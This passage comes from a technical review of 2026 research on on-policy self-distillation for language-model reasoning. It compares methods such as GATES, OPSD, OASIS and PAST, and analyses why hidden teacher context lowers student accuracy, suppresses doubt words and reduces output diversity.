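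The gated student leads on all four public benchmarks, which provide better evidence for the gate because they have real answer keys and many more questions. But its lead depends on how the models answer. With greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next token, GATES averages 40.0 and fine-tuning on all the tutor's responses averages 40.3. On pass@8, they score 61.3 and 60.6. Stein and colleagues conclude that the gate makes correct answers more consistent but doesn't raise the quality of a single best attempt.

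Majority voting normally improves on a single answer, but here it lowers the average by about five points for GATES and eight for ungated fine-tuning, possibly because the vote included responses that reached the 1,024-token limit or had no boxed answer. If so, part of the gate's three-point lead could come from more reliable formatting. The researchers tracked the share of responses with a readable answer, which would help settle this, but they don't report it alongside the scores.

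Formatting probably also accounts for a good part of the gain over the untrained model. Liu and colleagues tested the same untrained Qwen3-4B-Base and got 68.2 on MATH, 42.3 on Minerva and 34.8 on OlympiadBench, all higher than the trained GATES student's scores. The two groups used different prompts, graders and decoding, so this doesn't mean that GATES made the model worse, but it does suggest that the untrained model could solve many more of these problems than its 20.2 average implies. Its pass@8 of 54.3 in the GATES tests also suggests this, and training raised that score by only seven points. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that much of the improvement comes from making existing abilities more reliable, and that the trained student more often finishes with a readable answer.

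### What the ablations separate

Seven runs used different weights for the losses. Some include an optional reward, which Stein and colleagues call the "oracle" loss.

| Run | Off-policy | On-policy | Reward | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATES | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 35.4 |
| GATES without the gate | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 31.1 |
| GATES plus reward | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 35.7 |
| All losses at full weight | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 32.2 |
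| Mostly on-policy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 30.6 |
| On-policy and reward | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 28.6 |
| Reward only | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 33.2 |

The student in the "mostly on-policy" run scored 48% on the 50 questions, one question better than with no training. Stein and colleagues treat this run as GATES with the two distillation weights swapped, but it also adds the reward, so other runs better isolate the effect of the on-policy weight. With the other two weights fixed at 1.0, raising the on-policy weight from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered the benchmark average from 35.7 to 32.2. With no off-policy loss, raising it from 0 to 1.0 lowered the average from 33.2 to 28.6. Raising the off-policy weight increased the average from 28.6 to 30.6 and then 32.2. No run combines the gate and the off-policy loss with an on-policy weight of zero, so the claim that the small on-policy term adds a modest improvement is untested.

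The trouble with the on-policy loss may come partly from the tutor sharing the student's weights, and so changing with every update. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, tested this kind of sharing in CANON, a method that uses no document. A model answers each question 32 times, and a frozen copy of it then reads one of the responses with the most common answer and scores all 32. With this frozen teacher, the student reached 72.1% on a set of 390 mathematics problems. When the teacher shared the student's changing weights, training collapsed within five steps, and every response ran to the length limit without giving an answer. GATES didn't collapse, perhaps because it learns mainly by predicting text that the tutor has already written.

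GATES scores 35.7 with the reward and 35.4 without it, but this comparison can't show what verified answers would add. By the definition in the paper's appendix, a tutor response earns the reward if it matches the tutor's own majority answer, which is the same signal the gate uses. Stein and colleagues, however, take the similar scores as confirmation that GATES needs no verified answers.

The definition also weakens their explanation for why adding the reward lowered the student's score on the 50 questions from 62% to 54%. They suggest that the reward brought back correct responses to questions with little agreement, but in their formula the gate multiplies the reward too, so those questions contribute nothing. The drop is only four questions and may need no explanation.

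A similar problem affects an experiment in which the model wrote new questions during training. GATES averaged 29.8 on the benchmarks, and the best version with the reward averaged 38.3. Stein and colleagues think that harder questions lead to more confident agreement on wrong answers, and that the reward corrects this. But a reward based on the majority answer would reinforce those wrong answers, so either this experiment used a different reward or the improvement has another cause.

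Two runs that both appear to learn only from this reward also give very different results. The run in the table above averaged 33.2. A baseline called "Outcome RL" averaged 21.3, barely better than no training, and Stein and colleagues cite it as evidence that a sparse reward alone achieves little. They don't explain the difference. The baseline may have rewarded the student's responses, while the formula in the appendix rewards the tutor's.

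If so, the reward-only run achieved most of GATES's benchmark gain without distilling anything from tutor to student. It trained the model only to answer with the document, yet the benchmark score without a document rose by 13.0 points, compared with 15.2 for GATES. Penaloza and colleagues had likewise found that training the teacher can improve a student that shares its weights.

GATES doesn't include the run that would show how much the documents matter, a control with eight answers and the same gate but no document for the tutor. The nearest equivalent is a baseline that Gkountouras and colleagues ran, in which a model trained on its own majority responses to questions where at least half its answers agreed. Its average over four benchmarks was 43.1 both before and after. The lack of improvement is only weak evidence that the documents matter, because the model was already tuned to follow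 instructions and so had less to learn about finishing an answer properly than Qwen3-4B-Base did. In SPICE, which also starts from Qwen3-4B-Base, self-play raised the average from 35.8 to 40.7 without documents and to 43.9 with them, so more than half of the gain didn't require documents.

### What agreement selects

Stein and colleagues propose that the gate works by filtering out responses in which the tutor makes a mistake partway through and recovers by rereading the document. A student that imitates such a response can't reread the document. In their account, the gate ensures that the student learns only from reasoning that doesn't depend on doing so. A simpler explanation is that the gate removes questions the tutor tends to get wrong. There were many of these, since the tutor answered only 70.1% of the training questions correctly.

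The paper's main evidence is the gap between tutor and student after training, which was 20 points for ungated fine-tuning (74% against 54%) and 6 points for GATES. The GATES student scored 62%, which implies that its tutor scored 68%. The gap therefore narrowed by 14 points, eight because the student improved (four questions) and six because the tutor did worse (three questions). The tutor's decline fits the paper's theory slightly better, since removing wrong answers ought to help the tutor as well, but a difference of three questions could easily be chance.

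The theory also has a logical problem. The gate compares only final answers, and all eight come from a tutor with the document, so the comparison can't show whether a student could answer without it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, their model read a passage about the scale of the solar system early in training and asked for the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Later, it used the same passage to write a question about an alien moon that exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The question gives the moon's size and distance, says the star is as wide as the Sun, and asks how far away the star is. A student that knows the Sun's diameter can answer this without the passage.

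Eight tutors with the passage would almost certainly agree on the Moon's diameter, because they can all copy it. They might well disagree about the alien moon, because it's easy to make a mistake in the geometry. So agreement can be highest where the tutor depends most on the document. In the pump example, all eight tutors would write 4,000 hours, the gate would pass the question, and a student that had never seen the manual would practise stating the figure as fact. Requiring self-contained questions doesn't prevent this, since a question that is clear on its own can still be impossible to answer without the document.

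Evidence from other methods fits the simpler explanation better, but it doesn't settle the matter for GATES. Gkountouras and colleagues trained and tested on the same questions, without using the correct answers in training. They grouped 1,493 results for individual questions by whether the model's most common answer was correct and whether at least half its answers agreed.

| Majority answer before training | At least half agree | Questions | Change in avg@32 |
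|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | 239 | +21.5 |
| Correct | Yes | 875 | +4.3 |
| Wrong | No | 338 | +2.6 |
| Wrong | Yes | 41 | −3.0 |

The gain was larger when the majority answer was correct, at both levels of agreement. No document was involved, so dependence on a document can't explain the difference.

The table also shows how a gate can do harm. A gate with the same threshold as GATES would discard the first and third groups, which gained 10.4 points on average, and keep the other two, which gained 4.0. When Gkountouras and colleagues added such a gate to CANON, accuracy on AMC problems fell from 76.5% to 72.1%. This result may not apply to GATES, where the student copies the tutor's text word for word and a wrong response is a bad example throughout. In CANON, the student writes the text, and the teacher can help with one step of a response even if the teacher's reference solution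 ends in the wrong answer.

*Verify Before You Distill* (2026) adds a gate to ordinary on-policy distillation on mathematics. The gate audits the teacher on each problem, using three attempts and a threshold of two thirds, and rejects the teacher's signal where the audit fails. The average score improved at both model sizes tested, even when the student learned nothing from the rejected problems. Screening out a teacher's signal where it is unreliable can therefore be enough to improve the student, whether or not the teacher's reasoning depends on a hidden document.

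Neither of these gates checks what the student can already do. *The Next Screenshot Knows* (2026) trains an agent that operates a phone, and its gate accepts a response only if the student chose a wrong action and the better-informed teacher corrects it. To check the correction, the program joins the teacher's most probable tokens at each position of the student's response and compares the resulting action with a demonstrated one. This avoids training on steps the student already gets right, but it needs a demonstration as an answer key. The gate would also accept the pump question, because the student gets the figure wrong and a teacher with the manual gets it right.

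## Spring and summer 2026: students that cite a reference they cannot see

The GATES experiments didn't show how often a student mentions a source it can't see. In April 2026, Yang and colleagues published a count for OPSD. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads images as well as text, on visual reasoning problems that a smaller model had failed in all four attempts. The teacher also received a correct worked solution written by a much larger model.

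The student that wrote "the reference solution says 'No'" had written earlier in the same answer that the reference solution uses nine values, so it assumed that the sample contained nine prices. It had no reference solution in its input, so it guessed both details and then reasoned from them. Ortega's model did much the same when it picked a box at random and treated its own choice as evidence of where the prize was.

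Such mentions became steadily more frequent over 100 training steps. Validation accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. The KL divergence between teacher and student dipped briefly and then stayed near its initial level. In ordinary on-policy distillation, where the teacher is a larger model with no privileged context, the divergence kept falling.

The early peak also appears in text-only mathematics. *Steer, Don't Tell* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) applied OPSD to a Qwen3-8B model that had stopped improving under reinforcement learning. The model's average score on three competitions peaked at 64.1, compared with 61.9 for continued reinforcement learning, and then fell quickly. The evidence on whether students mention the hidden context is less consistent. Penaloza and colleagues, whose methods also reward successful attempts, found with a keyword search that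 such mentions rose in the training text, but they found no meaningful increase when they tested the student without that context.

### A loss that cannot reach zero

Yang and colleagues explain the plateau with an identity. Fix a question and the text so far. Write $p_T(v \mid c)$ for the teacher's probability of token $v$ given privileged context $c$, and $\bar{p}_T(v)$ for the average of that probability over all the contexts that could go with the question. Inserting $\bar{p}_T$ into the log ratio splits the expected forward KL in two:

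$$\mathbb{E}_c \sum_v p_T(v \mid c) \ln \frac{p_T(v \mid c)}{p_S(v)} = \mathbb{E}_c \sum_v p_T(v \mid c) \ln \frac{p_T(v \mid c)}{\bar{p}_T(v)} + \mathbb{E}_c \sum_v p_T(v \mid c) \ln \frac{\bar{p}_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

In the last sum, the log ratio doesn't depend on $c$, so averaging over contexts turns $p_T$ into $\bar{p}_T$. The sum before it is the *mutual information* between the token and the context, which measures how much knowing the context helps to predict the teacher's next token. The expected loss is therefore

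$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar{p}_T \,\|\, p_S) + I(v;\, c)$$

The student can reduce only its distance to the averaged teacher. A student also ends up matching the averaged teacher in the imitation gap, and Kujanpää and colleagues derived the same lower bound for stored documents in 2024.

Suppose a question about a pump is equally likely to go with either of two manuals. The next token should be A under one manual and B under the other, and the teacher assigns the right token a probability of 98%. The table shows the loss in nats for three possible students.

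| Student's probability for A | Loss, first manual | Loss, second manual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.595 | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| 80% | 0.153 | 1.484 | 0.818 |
| 98% | 0 | 3.736 | 1.868 |

The lowest loss a student can reach without the manual is 0.595 nats, which it achieves by splitting its probability evenly. This loss equals the mutual information between the manual and the teacher's token, since the manual reduces uncertainty about the token from 0.693 to 0.098 nats.

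If the student were close to such a floor, the KL would stop falling, as Yang and colleagues observed. But in their formulation the teacher shares the student's weights, so the target can move as the student learns, and that alone could keep the KL from falling. The plateau is also hard to reconcile with their explanation of the rapid early gain in accuracy, which they attribute to a large distance between the student and the averaged teacher. If the KL started close to its floor, the student had little left to learn from that teacher.

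### From a floor to memorised links

Yang and colleagues also prove something that weakens the case against OPSD. With the teacher held fixed, the floor doesn't depend on the student's weights, so it contributes nothing to the expected gradient. On average, training moves the student exactly as if its target were the averaged teacher. They therefore look for the harm in individual examples, where the gradient has two parts:

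$$g(c) = -\sum_v \bar{p}_T(v)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p_S(v) \;-\; \sum_v \big[p_T(v \mid c) - \bar{p}_T(v)\big]\, \nabla_\theta \ln p_S(v)$$

The first sum pulls the student towards the averaged teacher. The second depends on the particular context and averages to zero. In the pump example, the first sum no longer changes a student at 50/50. But an example with the first manual still pushes A's raw score up by 0.48 and B's down by 0.48, and an example with the second manual does the reverse.

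According to Yang and colleagues, the pull towards the average dominates early in training and produces the gain in accuracy. As it fades, the context-specific pushes become dominant and, they argue, accumulate rather than cancel out, until the weights encode links between questions and their hidden solutions. Their method, RLSD, avoids this by using a reward to set the direction of each update.

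They argue for the accumulation informally but don't prove it. Zero-mean noise is normal in training. Ordinary fine-tuning on text where A and B follow equally often would push each score by 0.5, slightly more than the teacher does. With small enough steps, the model would still settle near 50/50. Larger steps make the noise matter more, and Yang and colleagues trained OPSD with ten times the learning rate they used for GRPO.

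They expect accumulation because weights that encode these links have a lower loss later, so the optimiser tends to keep them. However, a link between question and solution that lowers the loss on *new* questions is the ability to solve them. A link would be a fault only if it worked for one training problem, or by coincidence for a few. An appendix adds a feedback loop, in which a teacher with the student's weights becomes more sensitive to the solution and so pushes the student harder. This is also an assertion, and it wouldn't apply to Zhao's version of OPSD, where the teacher is frozen.

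A smaller problem is that their formula for the size of the context-specific pushes leaves out interactions between tokens. They call the result a lower bound, but it can be too high. Suppose the student gives A and B a probability of 1% each and a third token 98%, while the teacher switches between A and B as before. For the raw scores, the formula gives a mean squared push of 0.89, but the correct value is 0.46.

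The most serious difficulty is that the training set pairs each problem with one fixed solution. Once a student has memorised these pairs, nothing about the context is uncertain, and the floor on the training set is zero. If question 1 always comes with the first manual and question 2 with the second, a student can put 98% on A for question 1 and 98% on B for question 2, and match its teacher exactly. Yang and colleagues reply that the solution is still uncertain to a student that can neither see nor deduce it, but this is true only until the student memorises it. With fixed pairs, memorising doesn't require accumulated noise, because the average gradient over the training set favours it.

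It probably doesn't explain their own observations, though. At their stated batch size of 256, 100 steps use 25,600 problems from a set of about 123,000. The student may not have seen any problem twice, so it had little chance to lower its loss by recalling a solution.

Whether memorising is a fault depends on the aim. To store the pump manual, a student has to memorise this link between question and answer, but a memorised solution to one training problem doesn't help with the next. Robert and Qader therefore rank privileged contexts by how much they presuppose the solution. The more a context presupposes it, the more likely the student is to memorise the context instead of learning from it.

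Lu and colleagues' membership attacks suggest that students retain traces of individual records, but Yang and colleagues' mathematics doesn't establish that memorised links cause the early peak or the mentions.

Later papers often treat the matter as settled. *DemoPSD* (2026) states that Yang and colleagues "proved" the setting ill-posed, then repeats the whole argument, from the floor to memorised links. *CEPO* (2026) offers as empirical confirmation that OPSD and SDPO scored below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks. But a drop in accuracy has many possible causes, and in Yang and colleagues' own results OPSD scored above the untrained model on all five benchmarks, by an average of one point.

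### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "reference solution" is not specific to any particular solution. If every teacher prompt includes a reference solution, the teacher may mention one on any problem, so the averaged teacher also assigns the phrase some probability. A student that matched this average perfectly would cite a reference about as often as the teacher does on the same text. It would learn to do so from the part of the gradient that Yang and colleagues consider benign. They come close to this explanation when they note that a teacher that often uses phrases like "according to the hint" will pass them on.

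Teachers can use such phrases very often. Wu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B continue failed attempts at 197 problems with a hint in its input, and found an average of 25.44 matches per response to a list of telltale phrases. In *IdeaAnchor* (2026), a model was given a prompt with a hidden rubric and no instruction against mentioning it, and it referred to the rubric in every output.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the exercise with the same attempts and hints, but restricted the model to tokens that had a probability above 2% without the hint. The average fell to 0.02, so the phrases depended on tokens that the model would hardly ever choose without the hint. Much of the useful guidance also depended on these tokens, since the share of correct continuations fell from 68.6% to 5.7%.

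An experiment by Yang and colleagues fits this explanation as well as it fits theirs. They compared three targets for the student:

- the teacher's full distribution;
- only the teacher's most probable token;
- only the student's most probable token, weighted by the teacher's probability for it.

Mentions of the unseen reference increased in all three runs. They were most frequent with the teacher's top token, followed by the full distribution and then the student's top token. Accuracy declined faster where mentions were more frequent. Yang and colleagues explain the order by "leakage bandwidth", the amount of context-specific information that reaches the gradient. Bandwidth alone would put the full distribution first, since they say it has the widest, so they add that the teacher's top token carries its information in a more concentrated form.

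The shared phrase would explain the same order more directly. If "reference" is the teacher's most probable next word at 40%, keeping only the teacher's top token raises it to 100%. Keeping only the student's top token gives "reference" no direct support until it is already the student's most probable next word. Repeating the run with the teacher instructed never to mention the solution could separate the explanations. The mutual information would stay high, because the teacher would still use the solution's content, but the phrase should become rare.

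### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

Averaging can also cancel all the information a teacher has. *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, August 2026) proves this with a small example. The task is to write a string of $T$ identical bits. The student picks each bit at random, so it succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$, or once in 512 attempts for ten bits.

The teacher reads the student's complete string before scoring it. At every position, it predicts the value of the string's final bit. If the teacher wrote a string with this information, it would repeat that bit ten times and always succeed. But the student sees only the bits so far, which carry no information about the final one. Averaged over the possible final bits, the teacher's prediction at every position is therefore 50/50, which is what the student predicts already. Exact distillation leaves the student unchanged, at one success in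 512. This is the pump example with a teacher that gives its prediction 100% probability, and the whole loss of 0.693 nats is a floor that the student cannot get below.

The student could do the task without the hidden bit by writing either bit first and then repeating it. It would learn this from the same teacher by *off-policy* distillation, because every string the teacher writes consists of one repeated bit. On-policy training fails here because the student's own strings are random, so nothing the student can see predicts which bit the teacher will favor.

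Feng and colleagues also work out when a teacher's advice does survive averaging. Let $Q(a)$ be the student's chance of success if it writes token $a$ next and then continues as usual. The advice has positive value at that point if the averaged teacher moves probability towards tokens with a higher $Q$:

$$\sum_a \big(\bar{p}_T(a) - p_S(a)\big)\, Q(a) > 0$$

For example, suppose a student starts by factorising an expression 40% of the time. The teacher does so 90% of the time when given one worked solution and 50% when given another, for an average of 70%. If factorising raises the student's chance of success from 20% to 50%, then moving the student from 40% to 70% raises its overall success rate by 0.3 × 0.3, or nine percentage points. With either solution, the teacher factorises more often than the student, though by different amounts.

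The method in PAST is meant to produce teachers of this kind. It gives the teacher the student's whole attempt as well as the worked solution, and trains the teacher before each student update. On failed attempts, the teacher learns to find correct continuations, with a penalty for straying from what the student would write. On correct attempts, the teacher learns to reproduce the student's distribution.

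With Qwen3-1.7B and three training seeds, ordinary OPSD averaged 42.8 across three mathematics competitions and PAST averaged 48.4. Giving the teacher the attempt without training the teacher reached only 43.4, and training the teacher without the attempt reached 42.9. The extra information helped little until the teacher had learned to use it in a way the student could follow. In a single run with Qwen3-4B, PAST's gain was much smaller, from 47.7 to 48.5.

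### The teacher's advantage on failed attempts

In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (September 2026) measured where in a response the worked solution gives the teacher an advantage. They cut student responses at five points, from 10% to 90% of their length, and let the model continue from each cut with different information in its input. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the correct answer.

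| Extra input | Failed response, 1.7B | Failed response, 4B | Correct response, 1.7B | Correct response, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the student) | 37 | 50 | 95 | 97 |
| Worked solution | 77 | 67 | 99 | 99 |
| Final answer only | 61 | 59 | 98 | 98 |
| Solution without its answer | 59 | 57 | 95 | 95 |
| Solution to another problem | 32 | 37 | 91 | 93 |

The informed teacher has a large advantage on failed responses and almost none on correct ones. Much of that advantage comes from knowing the answer. When the researchers excluded problems where the answer reappeared elsewhere in the text, the 4B model given the solution without its answer scored only one point higher than the student. At 1.7B, the difference was still 13 points.

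However, most of the "failed" responses were unfinished. In the 1.7B training run, 28% of responses were correct, 62% stopped at the limit of 1,024 tokens, and about 10% finished with a wrong answer. The continuations had up to 2,048 further tokens. So the gap between 77% and 37% measures the ability to complete a half-written solution quickly more than the ability to recover from a mistake.

Hossain and colleagues prove a proposition that covers the averaged student, the mutual-information floor and entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The averaged teacher has at least as much entropy as the individual teachers do on average. In the pump example, each teacher has an entropy of 0.098 nats and the best student has 0.693. OPSD should therefore make a student less decisive wherever its teacher relies on the solution. The 1.7B student's entropy did rise during OPSD, from 0.40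 to 0.70.

They acknowledge two limits to the proposition. A capable student could infer the fixed solution from the problem, as in the objection to Yang and colleagues' floor. The proposition also assumes ordinary forward KL, while OPSD caps each token's contribution. Besides switching off some updates, the cap can push the student further from its teacher. In the two-token example from the start of this report, the teacher gives A and B 0.5 each and the student gives them 0.9 and 0.1. B's contribution is far above OPSD's cap of 0.05, so it drops out of the gradient. A's contribution remains and falls as the student gives A *more* probability, so training moves A even further above the teacher's 0.5.

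With a large vocabulary, a capped token's probability can still rise, because all the other scores change too. But the cap removed 94% to 97% of the positive part of the loss, and about three tokens in ten had at least one capped entry. As a student drifts from its teacher, it hits the cap more often, which could cause further drift. Hossain and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason, unrelated to hidden solutions, why both OPSD and their own method get worse late in training.

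Their remedy, OASIS, trains only on responses that reach the right answer:

1. The student writes eight responses to each problem, and a program checks the final answers.
2. If none is correct, the problem is normally skipped.
3. Otherwise, the shortest correct response becomes the text that the teacher scores.
4. In place of the worked solution, the teacher receives another of the student's attempts at the same problem, usually one that failed.

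The loss is the same as in OPSD. The scores below are avg@12, averaged over three competitions.

| Model | Untrained | OPSD | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 40.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.9 | 61.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 62.8 | 65.8 |

OPSD's gain shrinks from 3.1 points to 0.1 as the model grows. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's shrinking advantage, which they measured only for the two smaller models. How much the gain shrinks also depends on the training budget. In a second comparison, OPSD trained on twice as many problems per step for up to 200 steps and averaged 64.8 with the 8B model, 2.2 points above the untrained model. OASIS's lead in that comparison was one point at 8B and 0.1 at 4B. In the main comparison, they trained each method only once, and they consider the difference at 1.7B inconclusive.

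OASIS needs only final answers, but it generates about sixteen times as many tokens as OPSD in the same number of steps. GRPO, which used the same answer checks, improved on the untrained models by only 0.2 to 0.6 points, so the teacher's token-by-token signal may well help. The comparison doesn't include ordinary fine-tuning on the same short correct responses, which would be a closer test.

Surprisingly, a failed attempt can replace a worked solution. On correct responses, the choice of reference hardly affects the teacher. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), replacing the solution with a failed attempt moved the 1.7B teacher's distribution by 0.065, and leaving the reference block empty moved it by 0.051. Hossain and colleagues also attribute 55% of the KL gap between the OPSD teacher and its student to the teacher's thinking mode, 15% to the reference block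 and its instructions, and 30% to the solution's content. For the 4B model, the solution's content accounted for 17%.

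## March to November 2026: what the hidden context adds and what it takes away

A teacher's hidden context can make its student less accurate even if the student never mentions that context. A teacher hesitates less when its input includes a worked solution, and several groups found in 2026 that its student learns to hesitate less too. Other groups asked how much of OPSD's benefit had come from the solution.

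### Teachers that express less doubt

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (March 2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, on 100 problems that it solved in one to four of eight attempts. They varied what else was in the model's input and counted occurrences of ten words that signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

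| Extra input | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Doubt words per response | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Full solution, including its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |
| The solution's final write-up only | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |

With the full solution in view, the model wrote much less and expressed doubt less often per token. To test whether this matters for a student, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct responses written without the solution and, separately, on 800 written with it. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 54.8 to 51.0 with the first set and to 20.2 with the second. But the responses were about 12,000 tokens long in the first set and 2,000 in the second, so missing working may have lowered the student's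 score as much as missing doubt did.

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison, in which the training responses differed from the model's usual ones only in expressing no doubt. The DeepSeek model's AIME 2024 score fell from 50.0 to 30.0. Three other models also got worse, but by only two to four questions out of thirty.

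On-policy training had a similar effect. With SDPO and full solutions as context, the DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. The fall was smaller when the teacher was given only the final write-up. It was larger when the teacher was slowly updated toward the student, probably because the teacher became more confident as the student did.

In contrast to these losses, SDPO made large gains on chemistry questions, where responses also became shorter. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the problems were. The chemistry set has six types of question, and the test uses the same types. Their mathematics set has 14,000 distinct problems, and they tested on other competitions. When they trained Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 of these problems, SDPO learned sets of up to 128 quickly, with responses up to eight times shorter. At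 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. The students trained on the fewest problems lost the most accuracy on other problems. A model apparently doesn't need to express doubt when new questions closely resemble those it trained on.

### Losses at long budgets

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) tested models that reason at length before answering. The teacher was a copy of the student with a full worked solution in its input. The scores are avg@16 over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, with up to 38,912 tokens per response.

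| Model | Untrained | After OPSD | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.4 | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0 | 68.3 | −5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2 | 60.4 | −1% |

When the training was repeated with three seeds, every run ended below the untrained model. But in a separate experiment with training on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, OLMo-7B-Think's avg@16 rose from 67.9 to 69.5.

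A control with a larger teacher isolates how much the solution contributes to the damage. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, the smallest student's score rose from 37.2 to 39.2 when the teacher was given only the problem, but fell from 37.2 to 35.0 when it was also given the solution. Both runs cut off the student's training responses at 4,096 tokens, so that limit alone can't explain the drop.

The harm appeared only when the token limit was long. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained students did as well as the untrained models or better. With 32,000 or more, the students matched the untrained models or fell behind, and they used noticeably fewer tokens. Qwen3-4B kept its score (59.0 against 59.1) when it trained on direct answers and was allowed to think only in the test, the combination Zhao and colleagues had used. At long limits, a teacher with only the final answer did less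 harm than one with the full solution.

Kaur and colleagues looked for the cause in *forks*, positions where the most probable next token has a probability below 25% and several lines of reasoning are still open. Putting the full solution in the input lowered the median share of forks in a thinking model's responses from 8.3% to 3.5%. It barely changed the share for an instruction-tuned model, which had fewer forks to begin with.

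### Why the loss penalises "wait"

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, explain the effect on individual words. The training signal for a token $y_t$ that the student has written is

$$u_t = \ln \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $p_\theta$ is the shared model and $c$ the privileged context. This is SDPO's log ratio again. It is also the *pointwise mutual information* between the token and the context, the single-token version of the quantity that puts a floor under the distillation loss. Mutual information is symmetric, so $u_t$ also measures how strongly the token suggests that its writer had the solution. "Wait" suggests the opposite.

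Suppose that after an uncertain step, a student gives "wait" a probability of 30% and "so" 70%. The teacher, which has the solution, gives them 3% and 97%. "Wait" gets a score of −2.30 and "so" gets +0.33. The student becomes less likely to stop and check, even though it may need to because it doesn't have the solution. On problems from AIME 2025, Shen and colleagues found strongly negative scores for "Wait", "Let", "Maybe" and "Alternatively", and strongly positive scores for words such as "Given" and "holds".

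Ideally, a teacher would discourage needless checks and encourage useful ones. In one of Kaur and colleagues' examples, the student was heading for a wrong answer and wrote "But wait", and the teacher that had the solution penalised both words. In another, where the student reached the right answer, its probability for "but" was about 330,000 times the teacher's. Without the solution, the same teacher tended to support such words.

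This pressure can hurt performance. When Shen and colleagues added the signal to GRPO, all five models they tested did worse than with GRPO alone. Qwen3-8B averaged 57.4 with GRPO and 30.6 with the combination.

It is less clear whether losing these words causes the loss of accuracy. Kim and colleagues tested this by changing GRPO so that every doubt word got an advantage of −0.5 or lower, even in a correct answer. The responses became shorter and less accurate, so suppressing doubt words can do harm by itself, though it did less harm than SDPO. Across Kaur and colleagues' five students, however, the wording changed only modestly. Checking words fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens, and backtracking words from 6.45 to 6.29. Kaur and colleagues say they haven't established a cause.

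### More correct answers, less variety

Discouraging detours might also leave a student with fewer ways to solve a problem. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied the form of SDPO in which the teacher reads one of the student's correct answers. They trained on science questions with three seeds and averaged the results across biology, chemistry, physics and materials science.

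| Model | Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

Self-distillation gave a better single answer than GRPO on average, but its students gained much less from fifteen more attempts. Because the comparison is with GRPO and not with the students before training, it doesn't show that they could solve fewer problems than before.

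Their explanation starts from the best possible student under reverse KL. Write $p_0$ for the original model, which also serves as the teacher, and $\beta$ for the strength of a penalty that keeps the student near it. The optimum is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left( \frac{1}{1+\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\!\left[ \ln \frac{p_0(y \mid c, x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} \right] \right)$$

Reinforcement learning with a similar penalty replaces the expectation with the reward. Two equally correct answers get the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. Self-distillation preserves the ratio only if the demonstrations support both answers equally, which they usually don't.

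For example, suppose a model can solve a problem by algebra or geometry and chooses algebra three times as often, so three quarters of the demonstrations use algebra. If seeing a demonstration multiplies the odds of using the demonstrated method by nine, the optimum with $\beta = 0$ has odds of $3 \times 9^{0.75 - 0.25}$, or 9 to 1 for algebra. If a second round takes its demonstrations from this student, the odds rise to about 52 to 1, and the model has almost stopped using geometry even though both methods are correct.

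Nicolicioiu and colleagues saw this kind of narrowing when models had to find a path through a graph. The self-distilled students learned the shorter routes in the training graphs and failed on test graphs that required the longer ones. Varied demonstrations from other models didn't help. The variety of next tokens was a poor guide to the variety of answers. On the science questions, the self-distilled students had higher token entropy than students trained with GRPO, but lower pass@16.

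Hidden context may not be the only cause. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) reports a similar problem in ordinary on-policy distillation, where the teacher is a different model and gets no extra context. On a set of programming problems, pass@16 was 73.5 before training and 72.9 after. Measuring the loss caused by hidden context would require a comparison with a student trained the same way without it.

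### AMPLE-MATH: one answer, six references

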